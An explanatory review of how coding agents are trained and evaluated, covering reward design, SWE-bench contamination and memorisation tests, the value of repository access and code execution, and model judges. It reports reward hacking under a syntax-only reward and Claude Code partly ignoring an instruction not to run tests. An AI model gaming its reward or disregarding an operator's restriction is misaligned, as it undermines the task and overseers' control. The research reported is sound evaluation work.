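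*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) dropped text similarity, used a model's judgement for tasks without containers, and added a separate stage in which agents learned from test results. In *CodeLift* (October 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues described a reward for passing every test as a standard recipe for training software agents. Part of the appeal of text similarity was that it could distinguish a nearly correct patch from a useless one, which this reward can't do. Xu and colleagues instead give partial credit based on the tests. They group tests that reject the same patches and give more weight to the groups that few patches pass, because if they only counted passes, a hundred trivial tests would outweigh one hard test.

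Similarity has also done poorly outside repository work. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with five different rewards and tested them on five sets of short programming problems, giving 20 comparisons with the untrained models for each reward. Similarity improved the result in 9 of them, running the code in 12, and static checking, which analyses code for errors without running it, in 15. So a reward can improve results without running code. These were small models writing short programs, though, so the results may not carry over to agents working in large repositories.

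### Why a weak score can help in training but fail as a measurement

Training often needs only a comparison between answers to the same task. In the method used for both Nemotron models, the trainer samples a group of answers and converts each reward *r<sub>i</sub>* into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The model becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

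Suppose the model writes four patches for a hard issue and all of them fail the tests. If the reward is the test result, all four get the same score of 0, so the model learns nothing from the issue. If the reward is instead similarity to the reference patch, and the four score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training can then favor the patches closer to the reference, although none of them works. According to *CWM*, this helps with issues the model can't yet solve and encourages it to locate bugs more precisely.

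Over thousands of tasks, it can be enough that patches closer to the reference are usually, though not always, closer to working. Errors that affect every patch for an issue equally also cancel out. If each patch gets an extra 0.15 because the right file is obvious, the group's mean also rises by 0.15 and the advantages stay the same.

A benchmark score has no such correction. The extra 0.15 counts toward the average, so a model that is good at naming files gets credit for fixing bugs. Under the BudgetBench formula, a model that finds the right file every time but never matches a line and fixes nothing scores 0.40. A model that resolves 35% of tasks by copying the reference patch and edits the wrong file on the rest ranks lower, with a score of 0.35.

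Weak rewards can also harm training. A model may learn to raise its reward without writing better code, which researchers call reward hacking. When Ouyang and colleagues rewarded the model DiffuCoder only for valid syntax, its score on a set of short problems fell from 65% to 49%, and they suspect reward hacking was the cause. Rewarding similarity to the reference can also discourage correct solutions that look different from it, a limitation *SWE-RL* acknowledges.

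Ouyang and colleagues found the drop by running the trained model's programs against tests. The *SWE-RL*, *CWM* and Nemotron developers also used tests to check whether their training had worked, and they reported resolved rates on SWE-bench Verified rather than similarity scores.

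## What does success from issue text alone show?

OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without seeing any code. A model could do this in four ways, each with its own test.

| Where the answer comes from | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The issue states the location or the fix | The error message includes the file's path | Remove the path or the suggested fix and ask again |
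| The name is easy to guess | A bug in RidgeClassifierCV is probably in a file called ridge.py | Ask about an unfamiliar project with equally descriptive names |
| The model knows the project | It has read Django's code and knows which file handles logins | Ask about issues from the same project that are newer than the training data |
| The model remembers the task | It has seen this issue together with its fix | Give it only the task's identifier and ask for the fix |

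A model can use several of these at once. When interpreting a benchmark score, the important difference is between knowing the project and remembering the task. Knowing where Django's login code is, as a longtime Django developer would, also helps with next year's Django bugs, while remembering how developers fixed one old bug helps only with that bug. Neither helps much with a company's private code.

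### Naming the file

Liang and colleagues gave their file-path task to ten OpenAI and Anthropic models. Some issues reveal the path, so the researchers also calculated a filtered accuracy that excludes issues containing file paths or import statements. This removes 135 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The scikit-learn issue should be one of them, since the user's script imports `linear_model`.

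The study first appeared in June 2025. A later version uses different comparison sets, and the table shows the range across its ten models.

| Tasks | Number | Accuracy | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 50–70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench projects | 217 | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 46–56% | 31–47% |
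| RefactorBench (reorganising Python code) | 39 | 17–51% | 15–50% |
| SWE-bench C# | 75 | 20–36% | 6–25% |

The paper's abstract compares 76% on Verified with "up to 53%" on outside projects. The 53% comes from the first version, which used about 155 early issues from the Python libraries pandas and PyTorch as its outside tasks. The best outside score on the later set is 56%.

Stated paths help a lot. o3's two scores imply that it was right on about 92% of the issues the filter removed, compared with 70% of the rest. But 70% is still high, so stated paths can't be the main explanation. The filter relies on simple rules and may miss other clues, such as the name of a class or module.

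Liang and colleagues conclude that models know the 12 SWE-bench projects unusually well, because the models do worse on other popular projects. The later data don't support this, since models with such knowledge should do better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from outside projects. Accuracy averaged over the ten models is 50% on both, compared with 67% on Verified. In the first version, the models did do better on the newer issues from the SWE-bench projects, by 59% to 46%, so the result depends on which issues the researchers picked.

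The paper also concludes that models remember individual tasks, and it has better evidence for this than for its other conclusion. Accuracy is 17 points lower on newer issues from the same projects than on Verified. Human reviewers had removed unclear issues from Verified, which might have made it easier, but the 200 SWE-bench tasks from outside Verified averaged 64%. With the filter on, they were only 2 points behind Verified, so the age of the issue seems to matter more than the review. But projects add and move files over time, so a model that learned mostly from older code would be worse at locating new bugs even if it remembered no individual task.

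The largest drops, up to 47 points, are on the C# tasks. These drops are weak evidence about memorization, because the language, the projects and the naming habits all change at once. RefactorBench has a different problem, which is that its instructions give the model much less information, averaging 15 tokens compared with 451 for a Verified issue.

### Reproducing the code

A file path is short enough to guess, so Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce code. In the function-rewriting task, the model fills in functions cut from the buggy file, and its score is the share of five-token sequences in its code that also appear in the developers' version.

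Claude 4 Opus scored 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on outside projects. All eight models in this experiment scored lower on the newer issues than on Verified, but the overlap varied a lot between models. o3-mini scored only 3.6% on Verified even though it had named the right file for 68% of the tasks, so a model can evidently find a file without being able to recite its contents.

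A patch usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a high overlap might only mean that the model has memorized the old version. To check, the researchers measured whether each answer was closer to the fixed function or the buggy one. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed version, but on newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code closer to the buggy version.

This suggests that the models had seen the fixed code. They could have done so without seeing the issue or the benchmark, because every later copy of a project contains the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 79% of the Verified patches in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models.

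In a third experiment, the models saw only the code before a change and had to continue it. The prompt didn't mention a bug, so the issue couldn't supply the answer. The researchers counted a task if the model reproduced at least one changed block exactly. The share of tasks counted ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some blocks may be only a line or two, which a model could get right by chance. The researchers report this only for Verified, so we don't know how often models would do the same with code they have never seen.

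### Comparing old and new issues

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name all the files that a fix would change. They compared Verified with BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. BeetleBox is a collection of bugs from many projects. They took 100 issues each from Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain, replacing any that were too vague. SWE-rebench adds new issues over time, and they used those from January and September 2025, after the models' training data ended.

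Each model answered once with only the issue and once with a list of every file in the project, but never saw any code. These results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are similar.

| Issues | Number | Issue only: at least one right file | Issue only: all right files | With file list: at least one | With file list: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 73% | 65% | 84% | 76% |
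| BeetleBox | 500 | 43% | 12% | 69% | 21% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 35% | 17% | 87% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 34% | 12% | 74% | 28% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues rely most on the "all right files" score, which is 5.3 times as high on Verified as on BeetleBox. They think a model might find one file by luck but would struggle to find them all without having seen the task. But the score also depends on how many files each fix changes. If most Verified fixes change one file and most BeetleBox fixes change several, finding them all is much harder on BeetleBox, regardless of what the model has seen. The researchers don't report how many files the fixes change. When one right file is enough, the ratio falls to 1.7.

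The file list makes an even bigger difference. On the January issues, it raises the share with at least one right file from 35% to 87%, slightly above Verified. The model's main problem on these issues was therefore missing file names. On Verified, it could usually supply the names itself, and the list added only 11 points. That could come from memorizing the tasks or from familiarity with Django's and scikit-learn's folders.

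The model can't have seen either of the two SWE-rebench sets in training, yet its scores on them differ by 13 points when it is given the file list. Some of that difference may be chance, as the September set has only 50 issues. So a gap of 10 or 15 points between two benchmarks is not, by itself, good evidence of memorisation.

### Issues that contain their own fix

Sometimes the model doesn't need to remember the fix because the issue already contains it. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read the 251 SWE-bench tasks that an early GPT-4 agent had passed and found that the issue or its comments gave the solution in 82 of them (33%). The same was true of 37 of the 112 tasks the agent had passed on SWE-bench Verified. In one SymPy issue, the user had pasted in the exact code that the developers later merged.

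These figures describe the tasks that one agent solved, so the share among all tasks may be lower. They also include solutions in the comments, which many evaluations don't show to the model. But newer agents also seem to benefit when the text reveals the solution. Wu and colleagues looked at 61 Verified tasks that all top ten agents solved and whose fixes were probably not in the training data. In 21 of them, the issue itself hinted at the solution.

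Two Django tasks show how complete these hints can be. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, complained that Django's login function did unnecessary work when the username or password was missing. The report quotes most of the function and suggests adding two lines:

`if username is None or password is None:`
`    return`

In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, named the module, and wrote out a new pattern for checking usernames. The merged fix differs from that pattern by one symbol at the start.

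A model that fixes either bug from the full issue text may just be copying. A filter that looks only for file paths with slashes would keep both reports, because neither contains one.

### Asking models to recite the fix

A model can't copy the answer from the issue if the prompt leaves out all or most of it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version of this test. GPT-5 had the issue, the reference patch and the tests for each Verified task. It questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. One judge model rated how much new detail about the task their answers contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

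All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or issues. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this affected. It prints an example from each model, but some examples are more convincing than others.

Gemini's response is the strongest evidence of memorization. Given only the identifier django-11099 and a request for the issue and the patch, it returned the right file, line numbers and new pattern. The pattern matched the developers' version, not the slightly different one that Grosse had suggested. Neither guessing nor general knowledge of Django can explain this, because the model had to connect the identifier with a particular change.

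GPT-5.2 was given the identifier for the login task and a few words about the missing username. It produced the condition that Augustin had suggested, including a check for a missing password, which wasn't in the prompt. The password check must have come from training, but the source could be the issue, the patch or any recent copy of Django. OpenAI calls the answer the exact reference patch, although GPT-5.2 put the condition in the wrong place. Django first looks for the username under other names, such as an email field. GPT-5.2's version of the function returns before this step, so a login that supplies an email address in that field would fail.

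Claude quoted several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, including a comment word for word. The fix for that task deletes those lines, and the prompt had already said what the fix was supposed to stop. This is good evidence that Claude had memorised part of the project, but it doesn't show that Claude had seen the fix.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which could have come from the release notes. This information about the project's later history helped with a test that a newcomer would probably fail.

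The same probes on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a whole patch from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of contamination and partly because of faulty tests.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models leak details of Verified tasks. They split each issue into pieces and revealed them one at a time, starting with the vaguest. After each piece, human experts checked whether the model had produced any details about the task that weren't yet in the prompt. They found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of tasks for every model. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The 18% figure is better evidence that models remember the tasks, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function,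 which someone who knew the project well might also do.

In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tested for memorisation by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified issues five times each, in separate sessions and without any code, a setup Song also calls lite mode. Song assumed that a remembered answer would stay the same and a reasoned one would vary. For each of two issues, the model wrote five identical patches that closely matched the reference, with no reasoning beforehand, and Song concluded that it had memorised them.

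Those two tasks were the Django login and username bugs. Song's prompts contained the issue text, so the model could have copied the suggested fixes and got the same result every time. The fixes are also so short that they leave little room for variation. Rerunning the test with the suggestions removed from the issues would help show whether the model copied them. On the Astropy task, which was also in the set, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches, none close to the reference.

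### Changing the names in the code

All of these tests show that models know things about SWE-bench before they open the repository. Chen and colleagues also measured how much this helps an agent that can see the code. They disguised the projects in four ways and ran the agents in full mode:

1. They reworded the issue.
2. They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions. For example, `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`.
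3. They changed the order of definitions within files.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same.

A program translated between the new names and the old ones, so the original tests still worked. The table gives the resolved rates.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
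| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other models, most or all of the drop remained when the researchers changed only the names. Rewording the issue made little difference, so the agents weren't relying on its exact wording to trigger a memory. They mainly had more trouble finding things in the project. For the two models with published breakdowns, more than 80% of the extra actions were used to explore the project. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

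Disguising the names also removes useful information. A programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class has something to do with database queries, but not from `LedgerSuite`, so the change might slow down even an engineer who had never seen Django. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model's resolved rate stayed at 17.3%, or 19 tasks. A drop of about a quarter, like the one on Verified, would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a change that small.

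Wu and colleagues estimated the effect by removing tasks. They removed a task if the model could complete distinctive snippets from the project, which suggested it had trained on that project, and if the fix was still in the project's code when the training data ended. The best agents built on 2023 models lost up to 42.5% of their resolved rate, while the loss for 2025 models was as low as 5.2%.

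Even the small recent drop may overstate the effect of memory. The top agent solved 394 of the 500 tasks in the full set (79%) and 130 of the 174 remaining tasks (75%). But the remaining tasks are harder, since 14% of them would take an engineer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. If the agent had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, its overall rate would still have fallen to about 76%. So more than half of the 4-point drop comes from the mix of tasks.

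### What issue-only prompting is good for

Issue-only prompting is a good test of what a model already knows about a project. If a model can name most of the right files before it opens the repository, its full-mode score on that project benefits from knowledge it won't have of private code. Testing it on newer issues from the same project shows how much of that knowledge carries over to new work, and adding a file list to the prompt shows how much of it is just knowing the file names.

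Testing with issue text alone can also help find leaks, and it takes a few prompts per task. A correct path is too weak a sign, since it would flag most of Verified. A stronger sign is a specific detail in the answer that the prompt doesn't contain and the model couldn't easily work out, like the `edit_only` parameter. Someone then has to read the issue to check whether it gives the fix away. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened Verified and two related benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores.

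A task that passes this screening may still be contaminated, because a model may have seen the fix but fail to recall it when asked. Wu and colleagues found 30 Verified tasks that all ten top agents failed even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

A model that is good at finding bugs may also score low on issue text alone just because it hasn't learned the file names, as with the January 2025 issues.

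## How much do repository access and execution add?

An evaluator can measure how much access adds by scoring every patch with the same tests and changing only what the model may see and do. The table illustrates four levels of access with the scikit-learn task in which `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the argument `store_cv_values`.

| Access | What the model can do on this task |
|---|---|
| Issue text only | Guess what `ridge.py` contains and write a patch for it |
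| Issue and supplied files | Read `ridge.py` in the prompt and write one patch |
| Read-only repository | Search the project for `store_cv_values` and open any file that mentions it |
| Repository and execution | Run the user's script, see the TypeError, edit the code and run the script again |

At the third level, the agent can propose edits but can't run the project's code or tests. Each available study covers only one or two of the steps between levels, and the studies use different models and tasks, so their results can't be added together to get a total.

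### From issue text to supplied files

The first SWE-bench experiments, by Jimenez and colleagues, gave models the issue text along with files from the repository. Claude 2 more than doubled its score when the prompt contained the right files, but it still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks.

There is little evidence for the first level. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes its baseline as a single GPT-4o call containing the problem statement, with no tools. This baseline resolved 14.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. But the prompts probably contained something besides the issue, perhaps source code, because they averaged 5,000 input tokens per task and a typical SWE-bench issue has about 300.

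Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. At the GPT-4o prices it quotes, the baseline's tokens would cost about $0.03 per task, but the paper reports $0.054. The baseline's "patch rate" of 12.5% is also lower than its resolved rate, even though no model can resolve a task without a patch. The 14.0% is therefore a poor estimate of what GPT-4o can do from issue text alone.

Kumar and colleagues also gave GPT-4o tools for reading files, writing code and running tests, with a limit of ten steps. The model resolved 12.0%, slightly less than with the single call. Their full system, which divides the work among separate prompts for planning, coding, testing, debugging and reviewing, resolved 40.0% with the same model. If these figures are right, the tools made little difference until the model also had instructions for using them.

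A smaller experiment gives a better idea of the first level. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, took 11 tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library, and removed the source file that needed fixing. They asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to write the whole file from the issue text. Over three attempts per task, its files passed an average of 8% of the tests, and on eight of the tasks they passed none. When the prompt also included a detailed description of the original file, the average rose to 71%. Much of the difficulty at the first level therefore came from missing information about the file.

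In another experiment, Arman and Molybog let the model read the issue and name the functions and classes it needed, then gave it only the source code for those. Its edits passed 94% of the tests on average, but only 14 of the 33 attempts resolved the issue. The increase from 8% to 94% overstates the value of seeing the code, because the model also had much less to write, and tests of the code it left unchanged would still pass even if its edit was wrong.

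### One prompt or an agent

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, compared single prompts with agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each single prompt was 64,000 tokens long and contained every file that the reference patch changes, plus other code from the project. GPT-5-nano resolved none of the tasks from a single prompt, but resolved 31% of them as an agent with a command line.

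GPT-5-nano is the only model they ran both ways, and its result probably exaggerates the value of access. With a single prompt, the model had to write the diff itself, and many of its diffs had impossible line numbers or named files that didn't exist. An agent edits the files directly and the scaffold produces the diff, so these errors can't occur. The agent also had less to read at once, since its whole conversation usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens.

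Some models do much better than GPT-5-nano from a single prompt. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7% of the same tasks, and Raju and colleagues cite a similar benchmark on which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22%. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade to write patches from supplied files, and it resolved 43% of SWE-bench Verified when given the right files. Some of GPT-5-nano's 31-point gap therefore comes from the prompt's length and the answer format.

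Another way to study this step is to have a program guide the model to the relevant code. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) ran three open-weight models in six scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One scaffold, Agentless, takes the model through fixed stages to find the relevant code and write one patch. The model can't choose its own commands, and the researchers turned off the stage that tests the patch. Four other scaffolds let the model decide what to search, edit and run. The table shows how many tasks each model resolved.

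| Model | Fixed stages, no execution | Worst of the four agents | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 39 | 22 | 63 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 23 | 42 | 51 |
| Devstral-Small | 17 | 22 | 54 |

The best agent beat the fixed stages by 24 to 37 tasks. But with its worst agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next resolved 17 fewer tasks than with the fixed stages, despite having more access. The choice of agent scaffold changed that model's score by 41 points, more than the gap between the fixed stages and the best agent. The scaffolds also had different time and step limits. Because the agents could both search freely and run code, the comparison can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of running code.

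### Reading without running

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could read files but not run anything. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a request for one or more changes. Eleven agent set-ups could open any file in the project, and twelve others called a model directly, without an agent. The agents passed 45.0% of the tasks on average and the direct calls passed 28.2%. According to the paper, models see the starting code as well as the request, so the direct calls seem to belong at the second level of access.

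The two averages cover different sets of models, but nine models appear in both. Eight of them did better as agents, and the average gain across the nine was 3 tasks out of 21, or 14 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 6 tasks to 12.

Zhu and colleagues call this comparison observational because agents and direct calls differ in more than file access. In tasks with several successive changes, for example, the agents could see their own earlier edits, while a direct call received each step separately with some context. That can't explain the whole gap, since the agents also led by 63.6% to 44.2% on tasks with a single change. The scores also differ from resolved rates, because a solution that passed the tests still failed if it broke a rule about code structure, for instance by copying logic that it should have reused. No equally direct comparison of these two levels uses tests alone.

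Agents often read very little of a repository. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that agents opened while working on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it resolved, and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 read more widely, but opened at most three files in 55.7% of its resolved tasks.

For many tasks, then, one well-chosen file in the prompt would have contained all the code GPT-5 read. GPT-5 still had to choose that file, though sometimes the issue names it, and sometimes the model may have seen the project or the fix in training. An evaluator who supplies the file makes that choice for the model.

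Li and colleagues rearranged the repositories to make the agents depend more on searching, without changing what the programs do. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put similar-looking fakes near it, and moved constants into separate data files. The average resolved rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and GPT-5's rate fell from 65% to 49%. The average number of files the models opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

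The agents had full access to the repository before and after these changes, so the 17-point drop shows that access helps less when the relevant code is scattered or hard to recognise, not how much access adds overall. Such code may be common in large private projects. The fake files are less realistic, and the average doesn't show how much of the drop they caused.

Agents can partly make up for not knowing a project by searching it. When Chen and colleagues disguised repositories, agents that had to answer questions about them, rather than fix bugs, took 18% to 43% more actions and gave somewhat worse answers.

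Once an agent can search the repository, giving it more text about the code seems to add little. In a larger experiment by Arman and Molybog, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the whole repository. It resolved 33 of 58 tasks when the prompt contained only the issue, 29 when the prompt also contained a short description of the file to fix, and 30 when it contained notes from related tasks. The differences could be chance, but there was no sign of the large benefit that descriptions had when the file was missing.

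### Running the code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, ran the most direct test of what execution adds. They began with 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands. About 58% of the test runs succeeded, and the success rate was higher late in an attempt than early on, rising from 42% to 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands.

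Lin and colleagues suggest that agents understand the task better and choose better tests as they work. But an agent's tests would also fail at first and pass later if it fixed the bug by reading alone. To find out whether running code changes the result, the researchers had to stop agents from running it.

The researchers gave three agents the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and OpenCode used the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one condition, the agents could run code without limit. In the other, the researchers told them in the prompt not to run the project's tests or scripts, and didn't install its dependencies, but the agents could still search, read and edit files. The official harness tested every final patch.

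| Agent | Tasks | Resolved without execution | Resolved with free execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For Claude Code and Codex, execution added 1.25 points on average. Across all three agents, 547 of the 600 comparisons ended the same way in both conditions. In 29, the agent succeeded only with execution, and in 24, only without it.

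None of the differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Lin and colleagues also tested whether each difference was reliably smaller than 5 points, and found this only for Codex on Verified. Claude Code resolved 15 tasks only with execution and 11 only without it, a gain of 2 points over 200 tasks, with a rough 95% interval of −3 to +7 points.

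Claude Code also didn't fully obey the ban. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts gave a usable result, compared with about five usable results per task when it could run code freely. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified condition with software blocking the test commands. Claude Code resolved 63%, compared with 67% when it could run code. Codex almost never broke the rule, so its rows in the table are a cleaner test. They show a loss of one point and a gain of two.

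The extra tokens and time that execution required depended heavily on the agent. On Verified, Claude Code used about 63,000 tokens and 573 seconds per task without execution, and 167,000 tokens and 1,234 seconds with it. Over 100 tasks, execution added 10.4 million tokens and 18 hours of agent time, and Claude Code resolved three more tasks. Codex used about the same number of tokens and amount of time on Verified with or without execution.

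Banning execution also means that nobody has to install each project for the agent. This could save a lot of work for a company that wants to use an agent on hundreds of repositories. It saves an evaluator less work, because the harness still needs a working container to test the final patch.

The study also included prompts that allowed one or three test runs, or that asked the agent to consider the cost of each run. These prompts mostly did no better than a complete ban. Codex resolved 68% of the Lite tasks when allowed one test run and 74% when allowed none.

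OpenCode was the exception, doing best with a limit of one run, when it resolved 14% of Lite and 17% of Verified. Lin and colleagues suggest that a single well-chosen run suits a small model because test output fills up its limited context. But the limit was only an instruction, and OpenCode tried to run tests about 13 times per Lite task, so its better score can't be credited to running code only once.

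Two other studies changed how agents use execution without taking it away. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions about writing new test files and ran four models on all 500 Verified tasks. When the prompt discouraged new tests, Kimi K2 Thinking resolved 304 tasks instead of 317 and used 49% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 resolved 291 instead of 300 and used 33% fewer. When the prompt asked GPT-5.2 for more tests, it still resolved 359 tasks, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro, with a similar prompt, resolved five fewer than before.

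All four differences are small enough to be due to chance. The agents could still run existing tests and short pieces of code, so the result applies only to writing test files, not to execution in general.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools, all of which could run code: the agent's normal set, a set that was mainly a command line, and a single tool for running Python and shell code. Claude Code and Codex each tried 100 SWE-bench tasks. The choice of tools changed their pass rates by less than three percentage points, but Codex cost about 20% less with the single tool than with its normal set.

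### Reproducing a bug and correcting a failed attempt

An agent that can run code, not just read it, can reproduce the bug before editing anything, which may show where the problem is. It can also test its patch and try again if the patch fails.

Lin and colleagues argue that reproducing bugs helped little with finding them. Claude Code resolved 116 tasks both with and without execution. With execution, it ran code before its first edit in 64 of them, and about half of those runs gave useful clues about where to look. But it edited a correct file in 97% of the 116 tasks with execution and 98% without.

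These tasks can't show whether reproduction is ever necessary, though, because Claude Code also resolved all of them without it. The 15 tasks that Claude Code resolved only with execution would be more informative, but the analysis focuses on tasks whose outcome didn't change.

To correct a failed attempt, an agent needs a test that fails when the patch is wrong, and the agents often lacked one. Claude Code tested its patch in 80 of the tasks it failed in both conditions. In 65 of those, its tests passed at least once, but the official tests later failed. The same happened in all 52 such tasks for Codex.

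The scikit-learn patch that accepts `store_cv_values` but ignores it shows how this can happen. An agent that reran only the user's script would see no error and conclude that the bug was fixed. It would have to try reading the stored results to catch the mistake.

The ability to try again seemed to matter more in AgentForge. Kumar and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time and ran it on 100 Lite tasks. The full system resolved 42, compared with 31 without the debugging step and 28 without the testing step. They conclude that feedback from execution was the main reason for their system's success. However, the system resolved only 19 without the planning step. Inconsistencies in the paper's other figures are another reason not to rely on these results.

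Lin and colleagues tested the idea that execution helps more as bugs get more complex. They sorted the Verified tasks by how many separate blocks of code the reference patch changes. On the 13 tasks with four or more blocks, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it. The researchers say this refutes the idea, but a difference of three tasks is far too small to settle it. They also point out that some work outside their study, such as making slow code faster, may depend much more on running the code.

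### Do newer models need less access?

Older experiments tend to show larger effects. Removing the debugging or testing step lowered GPT-4o's score by 11 to 14 points in AgentForge, while banning execution lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by about one point. Tools show a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues cite the original SWE-agent experiment, in which purpose-built tools for searching and editing added 10.7 points over a plain command line. They found differences of less than three points between their own sets of tools.

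These comparisons mix different scaffolds, tasks and restrictions, so the models may not be the reason for the smaller effects. Contrary to the pattern, free execution didn't help even the oldest model in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Newer models may even benefit more than older ones from reading the repository themselves. In the results of Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 4 more tasks as an agent than through direct calls, and Opus 4.6 passed 6 more. The gain rose from 2 to 4 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed one fewer task as an agent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed two more. With only 21 tasks, changes of two or three are weak evidence, but they give no sign that newer models benefit less.

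Even if the gap did narrow on SWE-bench, it might not narrow elsewhere. A model that has memorized a fix gains less from testing it, so execution could help more on new tasks. Lin and colleagues try to rule out memorization by noting that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out. But the tasks come from bugs that developers had already fixed in public, so the fixes could still have been in the model's training data.

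If an agent resolves 95% of a benchmark without running code, execution can add at most 5 points, however useful it is on harder tasks. The newest models in the execution experiment are about a year old and resolved 63% to 75%, so they had room to improve. Clearly measuring the benefit for current models would require testing several model generations on the same new, difficult tasks in the same scaffold, with the software first blocking execution and then allowing it.

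## Can a model judge replace the tests?

A model judge reads a patch instead of running it. Unlike a text comparison, it can accept a fix that looks nothing like the developers' version, though it can also accept code that doesn't compile. Judges are useful for picking the best of several patches and for training agents. But they accept many failing patches, and the share of them they accept varies a lot between agents, so a judge's pass rate is a poor substitute for a resolved rate.

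### What the judge reads

The simplest judge gets only the issue and the patch. Li (2026) tested such judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, giving them the repository's name as well. Each judge answered "resolved" or "not resolved" with a probability.

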